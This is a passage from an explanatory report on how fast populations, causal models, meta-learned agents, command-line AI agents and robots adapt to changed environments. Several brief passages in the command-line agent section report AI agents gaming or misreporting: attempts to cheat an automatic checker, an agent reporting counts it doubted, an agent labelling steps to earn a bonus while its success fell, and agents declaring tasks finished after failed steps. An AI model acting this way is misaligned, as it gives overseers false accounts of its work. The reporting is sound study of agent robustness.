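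Gomulkiewicz and Holt introduced this view in *When does Evolution by Natural Selection Prevent Extinction?* (1995). Orr and Unckless explain in *Population Extinction and the Genetics of Adaptation* (2008) that Gomulkiewicz and Holt compared how long a population takes to fall to a critical size, below which a run of bad luck could wipe it out, with how long selection takes to adapt it. If the population reaches that size before it adapts, it will probably die out.

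Take a population of 10,000 that shrinks by 10% a generation and cannot persist below 100. It reaches that limit when

10,000 × 0.9^t = 100, so t = ln 0.01 / ln 0.9 = 43.7.

The population has 108 members left after 43 generations and 97 after 44, so it has about 43 generations to adapt. Starting with twice as many members would add fewer than seven generations. If the population shrank by 20% a generation, it would have only 20 generations to adapt.

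The improvement also has to begin well before the deadline. *Positive interactions within and between populations decrease the likelihood of evolutionary rescue* estimates the time available for the first adapted mutant to appear as the time the original population takes to reach the critical size, minus the time adapted mutants need to multiply. Mutants that grow by 15% a generation need 33 generations to go from one to 100, so in this example the first would have to appear within about 10 generations. At 5% growth they need 94 generations, so even a mutant that appeared at once would be too late.

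Shrinking also makes rescue less likely, because a smaller population produces fewer mutations. Orr and Unckless calculated the chance that a new mutation saves a population of 10,000. They assumed that one birth in a million produces the mutation and that it gives its carriers a 3% advantage. The chance is 3.9% if the population shrinks by 1% a generation, but 1% if it shrinks by 2%.

However, a deadline of 43 generations is too strict for a population that improves gradually, because each improvement slows the decline. *Evolutionary rescue in novel environments* (Barfield and Holt, 2016) describes the 1995 model, in which the average member moves a fixed fraction of the way towards the ideal in each generation. Suppose the population shrinks by 10% a generation at first but would grow by 10% a generation once fully adapted. If this gap in growth, measured in logarithms, narrows by 1% a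 generation, the population keeps shrinking for 75 generations but never drops below about 309, so it survives. If the gap narrows by only 0.5%, the population is below 100 by generation 59.

Anstett, Anstett and colleagues, in *Evolutionary rescue during extreme drought*, found evidence of such a race in the wild. They followed 19 populations of scarlet monkeyflower through the severe drought that began in California in 2012. Fifteen were on course to shrink. Afterwards, 14 of the 19 had growth rates above replacement, and three had disappeared from the monitored sites. Where the researchers could compare genetic change with recovery, the populations that had evolved fastest towards drought-adapted genes also grew fastest afterwards, and genetic change accounted for 46% of the variation in growth. The comparison is rough because it covers at most 11 populations, but better weather after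 the drought did not explain which populations recovered.

### Selection, learning and search compared

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares how populations respond to a sudden change under three kinds of evolution. Under Darwinian evolution, behaviour is fixed at birth and only selection can change the mix of behaviours in the population. Under Lamarckian evolution, individuals also learn and pass on what they have learned. Under agent-directed evolution, individuals first generate variants of their own behaviour and keep the best one.

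In the model, each individual chooses one of two actions, and a single event, the same for everyone, decides which action allows offspring. If the first action succeeds with probability p, a population grows fastest in the long run when a fraction p of its members choose it. If a fraction f choose it instead, the expected loss of log growth per generation is

p × ln(p/f) + (1 − p) × ln[(1 − p)/(1 − f)].

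Lo and Zhao call this growth regret. They changed p from 0.4 to 0.6, which makes the regret of the old behaviour 0.081 per generation. One individual in 10,000 already had the behaviour that was best after the change. They measured how many generations it took for regret to fall to 1% of its initial value. The last column of the table comes from adding up the regret under the same settings.

| Kind of evolution | Generations until regret falls to 1% | Typical eventual size, relative to a population adapted from the start |
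|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | 145 | 0.01% |
| Lamarckian | 22 | 65% |
| Agent-directed, one variant per generation | 6.2 | 86% |

Darwinian evolution takes less than seven times as long as Lamarckian evolution, but it leaves a population thousands of times smaller, because almost everyone alive at the end descends from the one in 10,000. Adaptation time alone can therefore mislead. If perfectly adapted individuals only just replaced themselves, a population of 10,000 under Darwinian evolution would typically fall below 100 after about 57 generations, long before regret had fallen to 1%.

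In the courier example, an agent needed at least 33 deliveries to tell a 60% rate from a 40% one with a 5% error rate. The population here faces the same two rates and sees one event per generation, so 6.2 generations looks too fast. It is possible because Lo and Zhao build extra information into the model. Learning always moves behaviour in the right direction, every variant is an improvement, and an outside evaluator picks the best. Experiments are also never fatal. The ranking depends on how effective learning is, too. Individuals here close 10% of the remaining gap in each generation, and Lamarckian evolution has the higher long-run rate only if they close more than about 7.8%.

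### Ashby's essential variables

The size of a population and the temperature of a greenhouse are both quantities that must not go too far. The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a general account of adaptation on such quantities. Ashby (1952), in *Design for a Brain*, called them essential variables. Shortening a man's hair from 4 inches to 1 is trivial, but if his blood pressure falls from 120 to 30, he will soon die. An animal survives, on this account, as long as none of its essential variables goes outside certain limits, and its behaviour is adaptive if it keeps them there. (Ashby includes inborn reactions such as shivering, so the word covers more for him than it does here.)

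Ashby's main example is a kitten that meets a fire for the first time. It may paw at the fire, sniff it or walk almost into it, or it may sit too far away and stay cold. An experienced cat moves closer when the fire burns low and backs away when it flares up, so that its skin stays at a comfortable temperature. The kitten can learn this by trial and error because most burns heal.

Essential variables also define the deadline for learning in general, as the time left before one of them leaves its safe range. If a greenhouse is at 12°C and loses 1.5°C an hour, the controller has eight hours to learn before the temperature reaches freezing. More insulation would give it longer. A slow learner with a large margin can therefore be safer than a fast learner with a small one, and insulation may be cheaper than a better learning algorithm.

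### Where the view runs into trouble

Lo and Zhao can calculate regret exactly because they chose the best behaviour, 0.6, themselves. Outside a model, the best possible score is usually unknown. Lo and Zhao also examine what happens when the evaluator has the wrong target. If the target is 0.7 instead of 0.6, regret measured against it falls just as quickly, but the learners' true regret settles at 0.023, a loss of about 2% of growth in every generation. Generating more variants only makes the learners reach the wrong behaviour sooner.

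Regret also requires a common scale for losses. A grower would have to say how many nights of wasted gas are as bad as a dead crop, which is at least possible. This is much harder when some of the losses are injuries or deaths. If a death counts as a finite loss, enough small savings will outweigh it, and if the loss is infinite, the agent can't do anything that carries any risk of death. Ashby's limits don't require a common scale, but someone still has to set them, and under them a narrow escape counts the same as a comfortable margin.

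If survival is all that counts, adapting faster than the deadline requires has no value. A population that adapts in five generations and one that adapts in 40 both survive if the deadline is 43 generations. The faster one is better only because it loses less while adapting, so anyone who prefers it is judging by cumulative loss.

That assumes a known deadline, though. If a population instead faces a 2% risk of extinction in each generation until it has adapted, its chance of surviving is 90% if it needs five generations and 45% if it needs 40. Real deadlines are probably uncertain in this way. Barfield and Holt simulated 100 populations after a sudden change, running each one 100 times from the same starting point. The populations survived in 44% of all runs, but one survived in 98% of its runs and another in only 3%. Most extinctions came soon after the change.

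## Does fast adaptation show that an agent has learned the right model?

It is hard to inspect a neural network and tell whether it has learned how its environment works, but much easier to change the environment and time how long the network takes to recover. If only agents with a correct model could recover quickly, adaptation time would be an easy test of understanding. Richens and Everitt's theorem about causal models concerns how well an agent does when it first enters a new environment, not how soon it improves, so it doesn't settle whether fast recovery requires a correct model.

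In *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms* (2019), Bengio, Deleu and colleagues proposed that how fast a model adapts shows whether it has cause and effect right. They assume that a change in the world usually alters only one or a few of the mechanisms behind what we observe. A model whose parts match those mechanisms then has only a few parts to relearn, so it should adapt faster than a model that divides the world up wrongly and has to relearn many.

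### Rain and umbrellas

In one of their examples, rain makes people open umbrellas, but opening an umbrella doesn't make it rain. A model with the true causal direction stores how often it rains, and how likely people are to open umbrellas on rainy days and on dry days. A model with the wrong direction stores how often people open umbrellas, and how likely rain is when they do and when they don't. Both can fit the same records equally well, because either set of numbers gives the same probability for every combination of weather and umbrella use.

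Suppose it rains on 20% of days, and a commuter carries an umbrella on 90% of rainy days and 10% of dry ones. Then the climate changes so that it rains on 60% of days, while the commuter's habits stay the same.

| What the model stores | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True direction: chance of rain | 20% | 60% |
| True direction: chance of an umbrella if it rains | 90% | 90% |
| True direction: chance of an umbrella if it is dry | 10% | 10% |
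| Wrong direction: chance of an umbrella | 26% | 58% |
| Wrong direction: chance of rain if there is an umbrella | 69% | 93% |
| Wrong direction: chance of rain if there is no umbrella | 3% | 14% |

The true-direction model has to relearn one number and the wrong-direction model has to relearn three. If each variable has N possible values instead of two, the counts are N − 1 and N² − 1, or 9 and 99 when N is 10. Bengio and colleagues argue that the number of examples a model needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters it has to relearn. (Parameters are the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns.)

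They tested this with two variables of ten values each, where one caused the other. They trained both models on plenty of data, replaced the distribution of the cause with a random new one, and let both models learn from new examples. They repeated this with 100 starting distributions and 100 changes to each, for 10,000 runs. The two models eventually predicted the new data equally well, so final performance couldn't show which was right. But the model with the true causal direction adapted faster, and the difference was largest within the first 10 to 20 examples.

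Bengio and colleagues then used this difference to find the direction of cause and effect. Their program starts by giving each direction a probability of 50%. After each short burst of new data, it raises the probability of the direction whose model predicted the data better while adapting to it. In their tests, the probability of the true direction rose to almost 100% within 500 bursts. The program compares cumulative losses rather than adaptation times, but the two models predict equally well at the start and end of adaptation, so the one that adapts faster normally has the lower cumulative loss.

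In all these experiments, though, only the cause changed. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that the advantage would have been smaller if the link from cause to effect had changed instead. Later work found that the advantage can even reverse.

### How far each model has to move

Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2021), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, pointed out that counting parameters doesn't prove anything about speed. Both models learn by gradient descent, which changes the parameters in small steps that reduce the error. The standard guarantees for this method typically don't depend on how many parameters have to change. They depend on how far the parameters have to travel. For these models, the expected error after T examples is at most

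(δ/c + 4c) / (2√T),

where c sets the size of the steps and δ is the squared distance from the starting parameters to the nearest best ones. Only δ differs between the two models.

This is an upper limit on the error, so it doesn't prove that the model with the smaller δ always learns faster. But Le Priol and colleagues also ran simulations, in which models that started further away tended to have larger errors after 100 examples.

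The parameters are scores, which are logarithms of the probabilities, shifted to average zero. For a variable with two values, each stored probability p adds to δ half the squared change in its log odds, ln[p/(1 − p)]. When rain goes from 20% to 60% of days, the log odds of rain rise by 1.79, so δ for the true-direction model is 1.79²/2 = 1.6.

By Bayes' rule, the odds of rain on a day with an umbrella are the overall odds of rain times a factor that depends only on the commuter's habits. Those log odds therefore also rise by 1.79, and so do the log odds of rain on a day without an umbrella. The wrong-direction model has to make the same shift twice and must also learn that umbrellas have become more common, which brings its δ to 4.1. If each variable has K values, it has to make the shift K times. This is how Le Priol and colleagues prove that when the cause changes,

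δ (wrong direction) ≥ K × δ (true direction).

So the hypothesis holds up well for changes to the cause. Suppose the effect changes instead. The commuter stops looking at the sky and carries an umbrella at random on 10% of days. The true-direction model has to relearn only one number, the chance of an umbrella if it rains, which falls from 90% to 10%. The wrong-direction model has to relearn all three of its numbers, but none of them changes as much in log odds. Since δ is the sum of the squared changes, one large change can add more to it than three smaller ones.

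| Change | δ, true direction | δ, wrong direction |
|---|---|---|
| Rain on 60% of days instead of 20% | 1.6 | 4.1 |
| Umbrella at random on 50% of days | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Umbrella at random on 10% of days | 9.7 | 5.5 |

With these figures, the true-direction model starts closer only if the new umbrella rate is between about 39% and 93%. Le Priol and colleagues prove more generally that the true-direction model starts closer if the effect's new distribution lies inside a certain region, and the wrong-direction model does if it lies outside.

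### Experiments with 20 values

They then compared how fast the two models adapted with K = 20, starting from 100 distributions drawn at random from each of two priors. The dense prior makes all probability distributions equally likely. Under the sparse prior, each value of the cause nearly always leads to one of a few values of the effect.

| Prior | Cause changed | Effect changed | Average of five changes to each |
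|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | True direction faster | Wrong direction faster, by a smaller margin | True direction faster |
| Sparse | True direction slightly faster | No consistent winner | No consistent winner |

Under the sparse prior, changing the effect produced errors about ten times as large as changing the cause did, and these larger errors hid the small difference between the models.

Under the dense prior, then, someone who averages over both kinds of change would still pick the right model. Bengio and colleagues used this prior. Speed works best as a test here, but it is hardly needed, because the causal direction can usually be inferred from the two variables' distributions. Each probability of the effect is an average over all the values of the cause, so the effect's distribution tends to be more even than the cause's. With ten values, guessing that the variable with the more even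 distribution is the effect is wrong only about once in 1,000 cases.

Le Priol and colleagues also tried changing the effect's distribution for just one value of the cause. The true-direction model then has only 20 parameters to relearn, compared with 420 for the wrong-direction model, yet it had no significant advantage. *Adaptation Speed Analysis for Fairness-aware Causal Models* (2023) extended the distance argument to three variables and again found that the wrong-direction model adapts faster if the effect changes enough.

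A model that recovers faster than another probably started closer to the new optimum. To conclude that it also has the right causal direction, an observer needs some reason to think that the change affected a cause. This requirement is awkward for a method meant to identify the cause, but the method may still work where people know that most changes affect causes.

### Training an agent to learn fast

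Engineers can also deliberately start a model close to what it will need to learn. In meta-learning, they train a model on many tasks so that it will learn new ones quickly. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced a well-known method, MAML.

Let θ be the model's starting parameters and Lᵢ(θ) its error on task i. For each training task, MAML uses a few examples to take a step of gradient descent,

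θᵢ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ),

where ∇Lᵢ(θ) points in the direction in which the error rises fastest and α sets the size of the step. It then measures the error after the step, on fresh examples, and adjusts θ to

minimise L₁(θ₁) + L₂(θ₂) + … + Lₙ(θₙ).

Ordinary training on the same tasks would minimise L₁(θ) + L₂(θ) + … + Lₙ(θ), the error before any adaptation.

Suppose a model has a single parameter θ, its error is θ² on one task and 0.1(θ − 10)² on another, and the step size α is 0.4. One gradient step covers 80% of the distance to the best θ on the first task but only 8% on the second, so MAML's starting θ is much nearer to the second task's best value.

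| Starting θ | Total error before the step | Total error after the step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.91 (ordinary training) | 9.1 | 7.0 |
| 6.79 (MAML) | 47.1 | 2.7 |

The MAML start has a far higher error than the ordinary start before adapting, but a much lower one after one step. On a task that wasn't in the training set, with an error of 0.1(θ + 10)², the error after one step is 23.9 from the MAML start and 10.1 from the ordinary one. Being fast on the training tasks has made the MAML start slower to adapt to this task, whose minimum lies in the other direction.

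Meta-learning sometimes gives a model real knowledge of its tasks. Finn and colleagues trained a small network on sine waves of different heights and positions. It could then fit a new wave from five points. Even when all the points were in one half of the range, it got the shape of the other half right, so it must have learned that the curves repeat. A network trained on the same waves in the ordinary way couldn't do this. But Finn and colleagues write that their approach "simply provides a good weight initialization", and they don't say that fast adaptation proves understanding.

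### The Adaptive Agent

A meta-trained agent can also adapt through its memory, with its weights frozen. DeepMind tried this on a large scale with its Adaptive Agent, or AdA. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes a simulated 3D world with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. Objects turn into other objects under certain conditions, such as when a yellow sphere is near a black cube, and the agent often has to discover these rules for itself. During training, AdA got one to six attempts at each task and kept its memory from one attempt to the next.

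On 1,000 new tasks, AdA's score rose with further attempts in more than 80% of cases. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players. It also did as well on its first attempt as an agent trained only for single attempts, so training for fast adaptation doesn't have to reduce immediate performance, although it did in the one-parameter case.

However, the 1,000 tasks came from the same distribution as the training tasks. One of the 30 hand-designed tasks required the player to use one object as a tool to move another, which was extremely rare in training. People could solve it, but AdA couldn't. This single failure is weak evidence that AdA was fast mainly on tasks like those it had practised.

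### Speed outside the training family

More recently, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* They trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on simple prediction tasks. Each task had ten hidden multipliers, and the network had to answer a new question using a series of worked examples, with its weights frozen. A set of ten multipliers can be pictured as a direction in ten-dimensional space, and they trained each network only on directions within a certain angle of one fixed direction.

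Networks trained on a narrow range of directions did better from a few examples than ordinary least squares, the standard statistical method, on tasks within that range, but they failed on tasks outside it. Once the range reached about 120°, which in ten dimensions covers about 94% of all directions, the networks could handle every direction, even the opposite one, but they were no faster than least squares. Most of the speed had come from a strong assumption, built in by narrow training, about which tasks would turn up, and broad training removed it. The narrowest network, with a range of 15°, was also less accurate than least squares when both had plenty of examples.

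Results from simulated robots are more mixed. *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that agents did nearly as well on new tasks as on familiar ones when the new tasks, such as some running speeds, fell between those seen in training. They did noticeably worse on tasks beyond the training range. *METTA* (2026) reports a better result for an agent with a long memory. On whole families of tasks it had never trained on, the agent's success rate exceeded that of rival methods by up to about 40%.

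The best evidence that learning speed can carry over comes from language models. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack. It played each game three times in a row and was rewarded for its total number of wins, so using an early attempt to gather information could increase its reward. They then froze its weights and tested it on two games it hadn't trained on.

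| Training | Maze, success on third attempt | Mastermind, success on third attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 22% | 27% |
| Rewarded for single attempts | 45% | 21% |
| Rewarded over three attempts | 55% | 59% |

Qwen3-14B, a larger model with the same training, matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The model had evidently learned something general about learning from failure. After losing once, it explored an average of 4.69 new positions in the maze, compared with 1.64 for the original model.

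Still, it is hard to say how far outside the training family these games are. In Mastermind, as in Wordle, the player guesses a hidden sequence and gets feedback on each guess. The original model had probably also read a lot about mazes and Mastermind before this training.

### What speed is evidence of

Fast adaptation is evidence that an agent started close to its target, meaning that its own way of learning could get it there quickly. An agent can start close because it has a correct model of the environment, because it expects only a narrow range of environments that happens to include the new one, or because its model is wrong but happens to suit this change. These agents may look the same until the environment changes in some other way. Timing recoveries from several kinds of change therefore reveals more than timing a single recovery.

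Even then, an agent can improve quickly while learning the wrong rule. *Scaling to Adapt* (Yan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied world models, which predict the results of an agent's actions. In one of its environments, a grid, a hidden rule determines how each command moves the agent. The model sees up to 256 examples of moves and their results, again with frozen weights. The examples raised its accuracy from 31.6% to 69.3% on pairs of rules that it had only seen separately. Examples from a wrong rule left it less accurate than no examples (22.0% against 31.8% in a separate test), which shows that it relied on the information about the rule in the examples.

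One of the unfamiliar rules was a gate that blocks sideways movement in certain places. With 256 examples, the model's overall accuracy under this rule rose from 66.8% to 87.3%, and an agent that planned with the model reached its goal in 30.7% of tasks, up from 13.0%. But in the cases where the gate should have stopped the agent, accuracy fell from 52.6% to 0.4%. The model often predicted that the agent would move straight through the gate. These cases were rare enough that overall accuracy still improved, which looks like successful adaptation on a learning curve.

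A better test is to compare the model with its rivals where their predictions differ. The two umbrella models fit the commuter's old records equally well, but they make different predictions about what would happen if someone made the commuter carry an umbrella every day. The true-direction model predicts that it would still rain on 20% of days, while the wrong-direction model predicts 69%. A few weeks of this would show which model is right without measuring how fast either adapts, although the tester has to be able to make the change and know that they made it. Bengio and colleagues wanted a method for learners that can tell only that something has changed, and for them speed may still be a useful clue.

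## Do AI agents that perform well also adapt well?

Most published scores for AI agents come from environments in which nothing unexpected happens. If the agents with the highest scores also coped best with a change, those scores would be an easy way to judge robustness. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, using agents that work through a computer's command line, typing commands and reading the output. They gave seven language models 345 tasks, each in a normal version and a version in which something the agent would usually rely on no longer held.

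### Breaking one assumption at a time

A random change to a computer often has no effect on a task or makes it impossible. The study's pipeline, AGNI, therefore starts from successful runs. GPT-5.5 attempts each task eight times, and AGNI keeps the task only if at least one attempt passes an automatic check. GPT-5.5 then reads the transcripts and lists the assumptions the attempts relied on, such as being able to save files in a certain folder. It proposes changes that would break one of these assumptions, such as making the folder read-only. Finally, it builds the altered environment and writes a solution that works there. The task instructions stay the same, so they don't mention the change.

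AGNI keeps an altered task only if the new solution succeeds and the original one fails, so the change matters but the task is still solvable. GPT-5.5 must also solve the altered task at least once in eight fresh attempts. GPT-5.5 then reviews the transcripts, and AGNI drops the task if, in any attempt, the model succeeded without dealing with the change or tried to cheat the automatic check.

An agent that finds the folder read-only can restore write access and carry on. Other changes produce no error message. In one task, the agent must count how many lines in some log files contain ERROR, WARNING or INFO. The altered version stores the same text in a different encoding, which puts a zero byte between the letters, so an ordinary search finds nothing. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini doubted the zero counts, looked at the raw bytes and got the right counts of 4, 3 and 8. In another, the generally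 stronger GPT-5.5 also doubted the zero counts, but it repeated the search and reported them anyway.

### The adaptation gap

Let P(normal) be the percentage of attempts that succeed in the normal version and P(altered) the percentage in the altered one. Then

adaptation gap = P(normal) − P(altered).

In a third version, the instructions state what has changed but not what to do about it. If P(told) is the success rate there, then

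share recovered = [P(told) − P(altered)] / [P(normal) − P(altered)].

If an agent succeeds 90% of the time normally, 60% after the environment changes, and 81% when it is told about the change, the gap is 30 percentage points. Telling the agent about the change recovers 21 of those points, or 70% of the gap.

Each model attempted each task five times, with at most 32 turns per attempt. The table gives success rates (in %) before and after the change, and the last row gives the average gap in percentage points.

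| Model | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 → 74.5 | 93.2 → 71.7 | 88.8 → 79.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 → 61.9 | 65.0 → 39.5 | 75.9 → 46.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 → 74.7 | 83.6 → 58.3 | 73.8 → 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 → 74.2 | 70.2 → 49.3 | 66.0 → 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 → 29.4 | 52.7 → 17.6 | 28.0 → 13.3 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 → 35.5 | 48.3 → 16.6 | 40.0 → 16.6 |
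| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 → 23.6 | 32.4 → 10.3 | 21.1 → 6.9 |
| Average | 84.1 → 53.4 | 63.6 → 37.6 | 56.2 → 39.8 |
| Average gap | 30.7 | 26.0 | 16.5 |

The average gap is smallest on Terminal-Bench 2, the hardest set, partly because the agents' normal success rates were lower there. Mistral-Large-3 has a below-average gap on that set but lost two thirds of its successes. On average, the agents lost 37% of their normal success rate after the change on Endless Terminals and 29% on Terminal-Bench 2, so the two sets differ much less in relative loss than in gap.

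Agents that score well on normal tasks also tend to score well after a change. On Endless Terminals, the correlation between the two scores across the seven models is 0.92. But the normal score is a poor predictor of how much an agent will lose. Its correlation with the gap between the two scores is −0.69 on Endless Terminals, where stronger models tended to lose less, but only −0.08 on Terminal-Bench 2. These figures are rough because there are only seven models. Models with similar normal scores could also swap places after the change. GPT-OSS-120B beat Grok-4.20 by 6.7 points on the normal Endless Terminals tasks and trailed it by 6.1 on the altered ones.

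The most striking case is GPT-5.4-mini, which had the second-best normal score on Endless Terminals but finished more than 12 points behind Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. However, Singh and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini's results to balance mild and severe changes in the test sets, which may have widened the gap.

GPT-5.5's results need more caution because it helped to build and filter the tasks. The filter removed any altered task that GPT-5.5 could never solve, which favours it. But the changes target the way GPT-5.5 usually works, which would put it at a disadvantage if other models worked differently. They mostly worked the same way, since between 91% and 99% of each model's runs on the altered tasks touched the part that had changed. GPT-5.5 dates from April 2026, and the gaps may well be smaller for newer models.

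### Noticing a problem and finding its cause

On Endless Terminals, telling the agents what had changed closed 71.7% of the gap on average, ranging from 59.2% to 82.1% across models. Most of the loss therefore came from agents failing to work out what had changed, and the rest from failing to cope with the change even when told about it.

Grok-4.20 adapted poorly even though it recognised a problem about as often as GPT-5.5 did, according to GPT-5.5's classification of every step in the altered runs.

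| Share of runs in which the agent | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised that something was wrong | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Identified the cause | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Found an approach that got past it | 77.5% | 47.1% |
| Repeated a failed approach at least once | 9.8% | 40.7% |

GPT-5.4-mini adapted in one run of a task but not in another. The agent had to start a server, and the altered environment blocked `nohup`, a command that keeps a program running in the background. In one run, the agent read the log, saw that `nohup` was the obstacle, started the server without it and passed every test. In the other, it kept trying launch commands that used `nohup` and never got the server running.

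Normal scores are a weak guide to adaptation partly because the first approach usually works in normal tests, so a habit of repeating failed commands has little effect on the score. GPT-5.4-mini repeated a failed approach in only 15.2% of altered runs, but once it had done so, its next step was another repeat half the time. For the three best adapters, GPT-5.5, Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the next step was another repeat between 6% and 10% of the time.

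In the ARC-AGI-3 games, leading models played efficiently once they had grasped the rules. Strong command-line agents show a similar pattern. GPT-5.5 completed 96% of the tasks in which it had identified the cause. Mistral-Large-3 completed only 57% of such tasks, so a correct diagnosis is often not enough for a weaker agent. More reasoning before each step helped some models. Raising GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high increased its success on altered tasks from 41.5% to 61.9%, but Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort.

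These results don't measure speed, since an agent that recovers on its third turn gets the same credit as one that recovers on its thirtieth. The three best adapters took an average of 1.4 to 2.2 more turns on altered tasks than on normal ones, while the three weakest took less than one extra turn. Counting turns without checking the results would therefore make the worst adapters look fastest. The weak agents were also quicker to give up. Mistral-Large-3 declared the task finished straight after a failed or partial step in 31% of runs, compared with 14% for GPT-5.5.

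### Training on altered environments

Comparing different models can't show whether becoming more competent makes an agent more adaptable, because the models differ in so many other respects. So Singh and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, in several ways and tested it on held-out tasks from Endless Terminals.

| Training | Normal | Altered | Share of normal success lost |
|---|---|---|---|
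| No extra training | 36.3% | 7.1% | 80% |
| 8,000 ordinary tasks | 56.9% | 11.1% | 80% |
| The same, while also learning to predict the terminal's output | 68.7% | 26.3% | 62% |
| 4,000 ordinary tasks and 4,000 altered versions of them | 59.8% | 29.5% | 51% |
| The same, with the agent labelling the purpose of each action | 64.3% | 37.9% | 41% |

Ordinary practice made the model much better at normal tasks, but its success rate still fell by four fifths when the tasks were altered, and the gap between normal and altered tasks grew from 29.2 to 45.8 points. Compared with the same amount of ordinary practice, practice on altered tasks nearly tripled the model's success rate on new altered tasks, and it didn't make the model worse at normal ones. Learning to predict the terminal's output also helped, as one would expect if adapting depends partly on having a good model of the environment.

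The same pipeline made the altered tasks for training and for testing, so the model may have learned the kinds of change that AGNI tends to make. On altered tasks from TB-Lite, a different source, its success rate rose only from 2.7% to 5.0%.

Rewarding an agent for behaviour that looks like adaptation worked badly in one experiment. The agent earned a bonus for trying new fixes after a failure, provided it had labelled a step as diagnosing the problem or revising its approach. With the bonus, it used one of those labels within two steps of a failure 88.2% of the time, up from 31.5%, but its success rate on altered tasks fell from 37.9% to 25.1%.

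### Changes that a robot can feel but not see

A command-line agent can often read an error message. A robot carrying a load that is heavier than it looks gets no message, but it can learn a lot from how much less its arm moves than expected.

*RMA* (Rapid Motor Adaptation), by Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), helps a four-legged robot walk on unfamiliar ground. They trained a walking policy in simulation and gave it 17 numbers describing each simulated environment, such as the friction, the load and the strength of the motors. A real robot doesn't have these numbers, so they trained a second network to estimate a compressed version of them from the last half-second of movements and commands. On the real robot, the second network updates its estimate ten times a second, while the weights of both networks stay fixed.

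The robot adapted in less than a second, whereas an earlier method needed four to eight minutes of walking data. It crossed sand, mud and tall grass without failing in any trial, and it got down the steps on a hiking trail in 70% of trials. Its training had included no stairs, plants or sinking ground, but had varied the simulated terrain and the robot's body widely. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the method works partly because this variation should cover the conditions the robot will meet.

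*RoboAda* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) targets changes outside the training range. It leaves existing robot-arm policies, which plan from camera images, frozen and corrects the commands that carry out the plan. It uses a model, trained on the unchanged robot, that estimates which command would have produced a given movement on that robot. If the policy commands a movement of 4 cm and the arm moves 2 cm, the model gives a command of 2 cm, which suggests that the robot now moves half as far as commanded.

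One odd movement could be noise, so RoboAda weighs three hypotheses for each direction of movement:

- Nothing has changed.
- The robot scales and shifts every command by fixed amounts.
- The robot's response depends on its situation, for example on whether it is holding something.

A hypothesis gains weight when it predicts the next movements well. In a simplified case where the hypotheses differ only in their scale factors aᵢ and have weights wᵢ, the best command for a planned movement p is

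x = p × (sum of wᵢaᵢ) / (sum of wᵢaᵢ²).

Suppose the plan is to move 4 cm, and the robot either works normally (a = 1) or moves only half as far as commanded (a = 0.5). If the two hypotheses have equal weight, RoboAda commands 4.8 cm. If the half-movement hypothesis has 90% of the weight, it commands 6.8 cm, and if that hypothesis is certain, 8 cm. RoboAda therefore corrects more as the evidence for half-movement gets stronger.

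Zhang and colleagues tested five policies in simulation under eleven hidden changes, including weak joints, delayed commands and a load of about 3.6 kg. With RoboAda, average success rose from 27.8% to 62.9%. When they scaled down the robot's commands, RoboAda's estimate of the scaling reached the true value within four to six chunks (short runs of planned commands).

They also compared it with seven other methods on one of the policies, Cosmos Policy.

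| Method | Success with hidden changes | Success with no change |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 33.0% | 95.0% |
| A version of Rapid Motor Adaptation | 44.8% | 90.0% |
| GrBAL, the best of the seven | 52.3% | 81.3% |
| RoboAda | 69.6% | 95.0% |

Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the rival methods to fit this kind of policy, so the figures may understate how well those methods perform in the settings they were designed for. Adapting can also hurt performance. GrBAL lost almost 14 points by adapting when nothing had changed.

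RoboAda can't help when the plan itself is wrong. In another test, Zhang and colleagues combined hidden physical changes with a visible event in the middle of the task. RoboAda raised the five policies' average success from 22.3% to 50.0% when the lighting changed, but only from 5.6% to 15.4% when the target object moved.

### One demonstration, then practice

A robot that lacks a workable plan needs more than corrected commands. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2026) studies how little help is enough. The study used π0.5, a policy pretrained on a wide range of robot data that takes camera images and written instructions as input. π0.5 failed every attempt at ten long household tasks in the LIBERO simulator, such as putting two coffee pots on a stove.

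For each task, they trained the policy on a single demonstration. They then froze it and let the robot practise alone, with only success or failure as feedback. During practice, a small new network learned to edit the policy's proposed actions, using its own estimates of which actions lead to success.

| Stage | Average success on ten tasks |
|---|---|
| Before any demonstration | 0% |
| After one demonstration | 33.5% |
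| After one demonstration and practice | 91.2% |

After the demonstration, the robot often approached the right objects in the right order but fumbled the grasp, and practice fixed much of that. Practice without the demonstration achieved nothing, because the robot never succeeded by chance and so had no success to learn from. The earlier training also mattered. When the practising network had to learn to interpret images from scratch, it failed to learn the tasks, and with general-purpose image features it needed considerably more practice.

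The method also worked on a real two-armed robot, whose success rate at putting a knife and a toy donut on a plate rose from 27% to 80% after five to six hours of practice. Each rate comes from 15 trials, so both are approximate.

### What comes from training and what from adaptation

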